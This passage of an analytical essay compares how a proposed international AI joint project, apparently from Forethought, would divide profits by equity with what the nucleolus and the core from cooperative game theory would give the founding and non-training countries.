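Profits would be divided according to investment, so the winners of a vote could not simply take them. The nucleolus, by contrast, ignores how much each party invested, except where that affects what groups could make outside the joint project.

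We can compare the equity split with the nucleolus by treating the other eight founders as one partner that could make nothing alone, and considering only the founders' part of the net return. By equity, the eight receive 15 parts out of 67, or about 22%. The nucleolus would give them half of what they add to what the United States could make alone. That is also about 22% if the United States could make about 55% of the total alone. If it could make 90%, they would get only 5%, and if it could make nothing without their chips and chipmaking equipment, they would get half. Forethought lists withholding such supplies among the threats these countries could make, but does not estimate how much the United States would lose.

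The 10% of equity for countries that stop training frontier models is closer to the thinking behind the core, because it pays them for giving up an outside option. But half of it would be split equally among these countries and half by population, regardless of what each could have built. A country with an advanced AI programme would receive no more than an equally populous country with none. The nucleolus gives idle partners nothing, so it would leave more for the few countries that could build a rival AI or help others build one.
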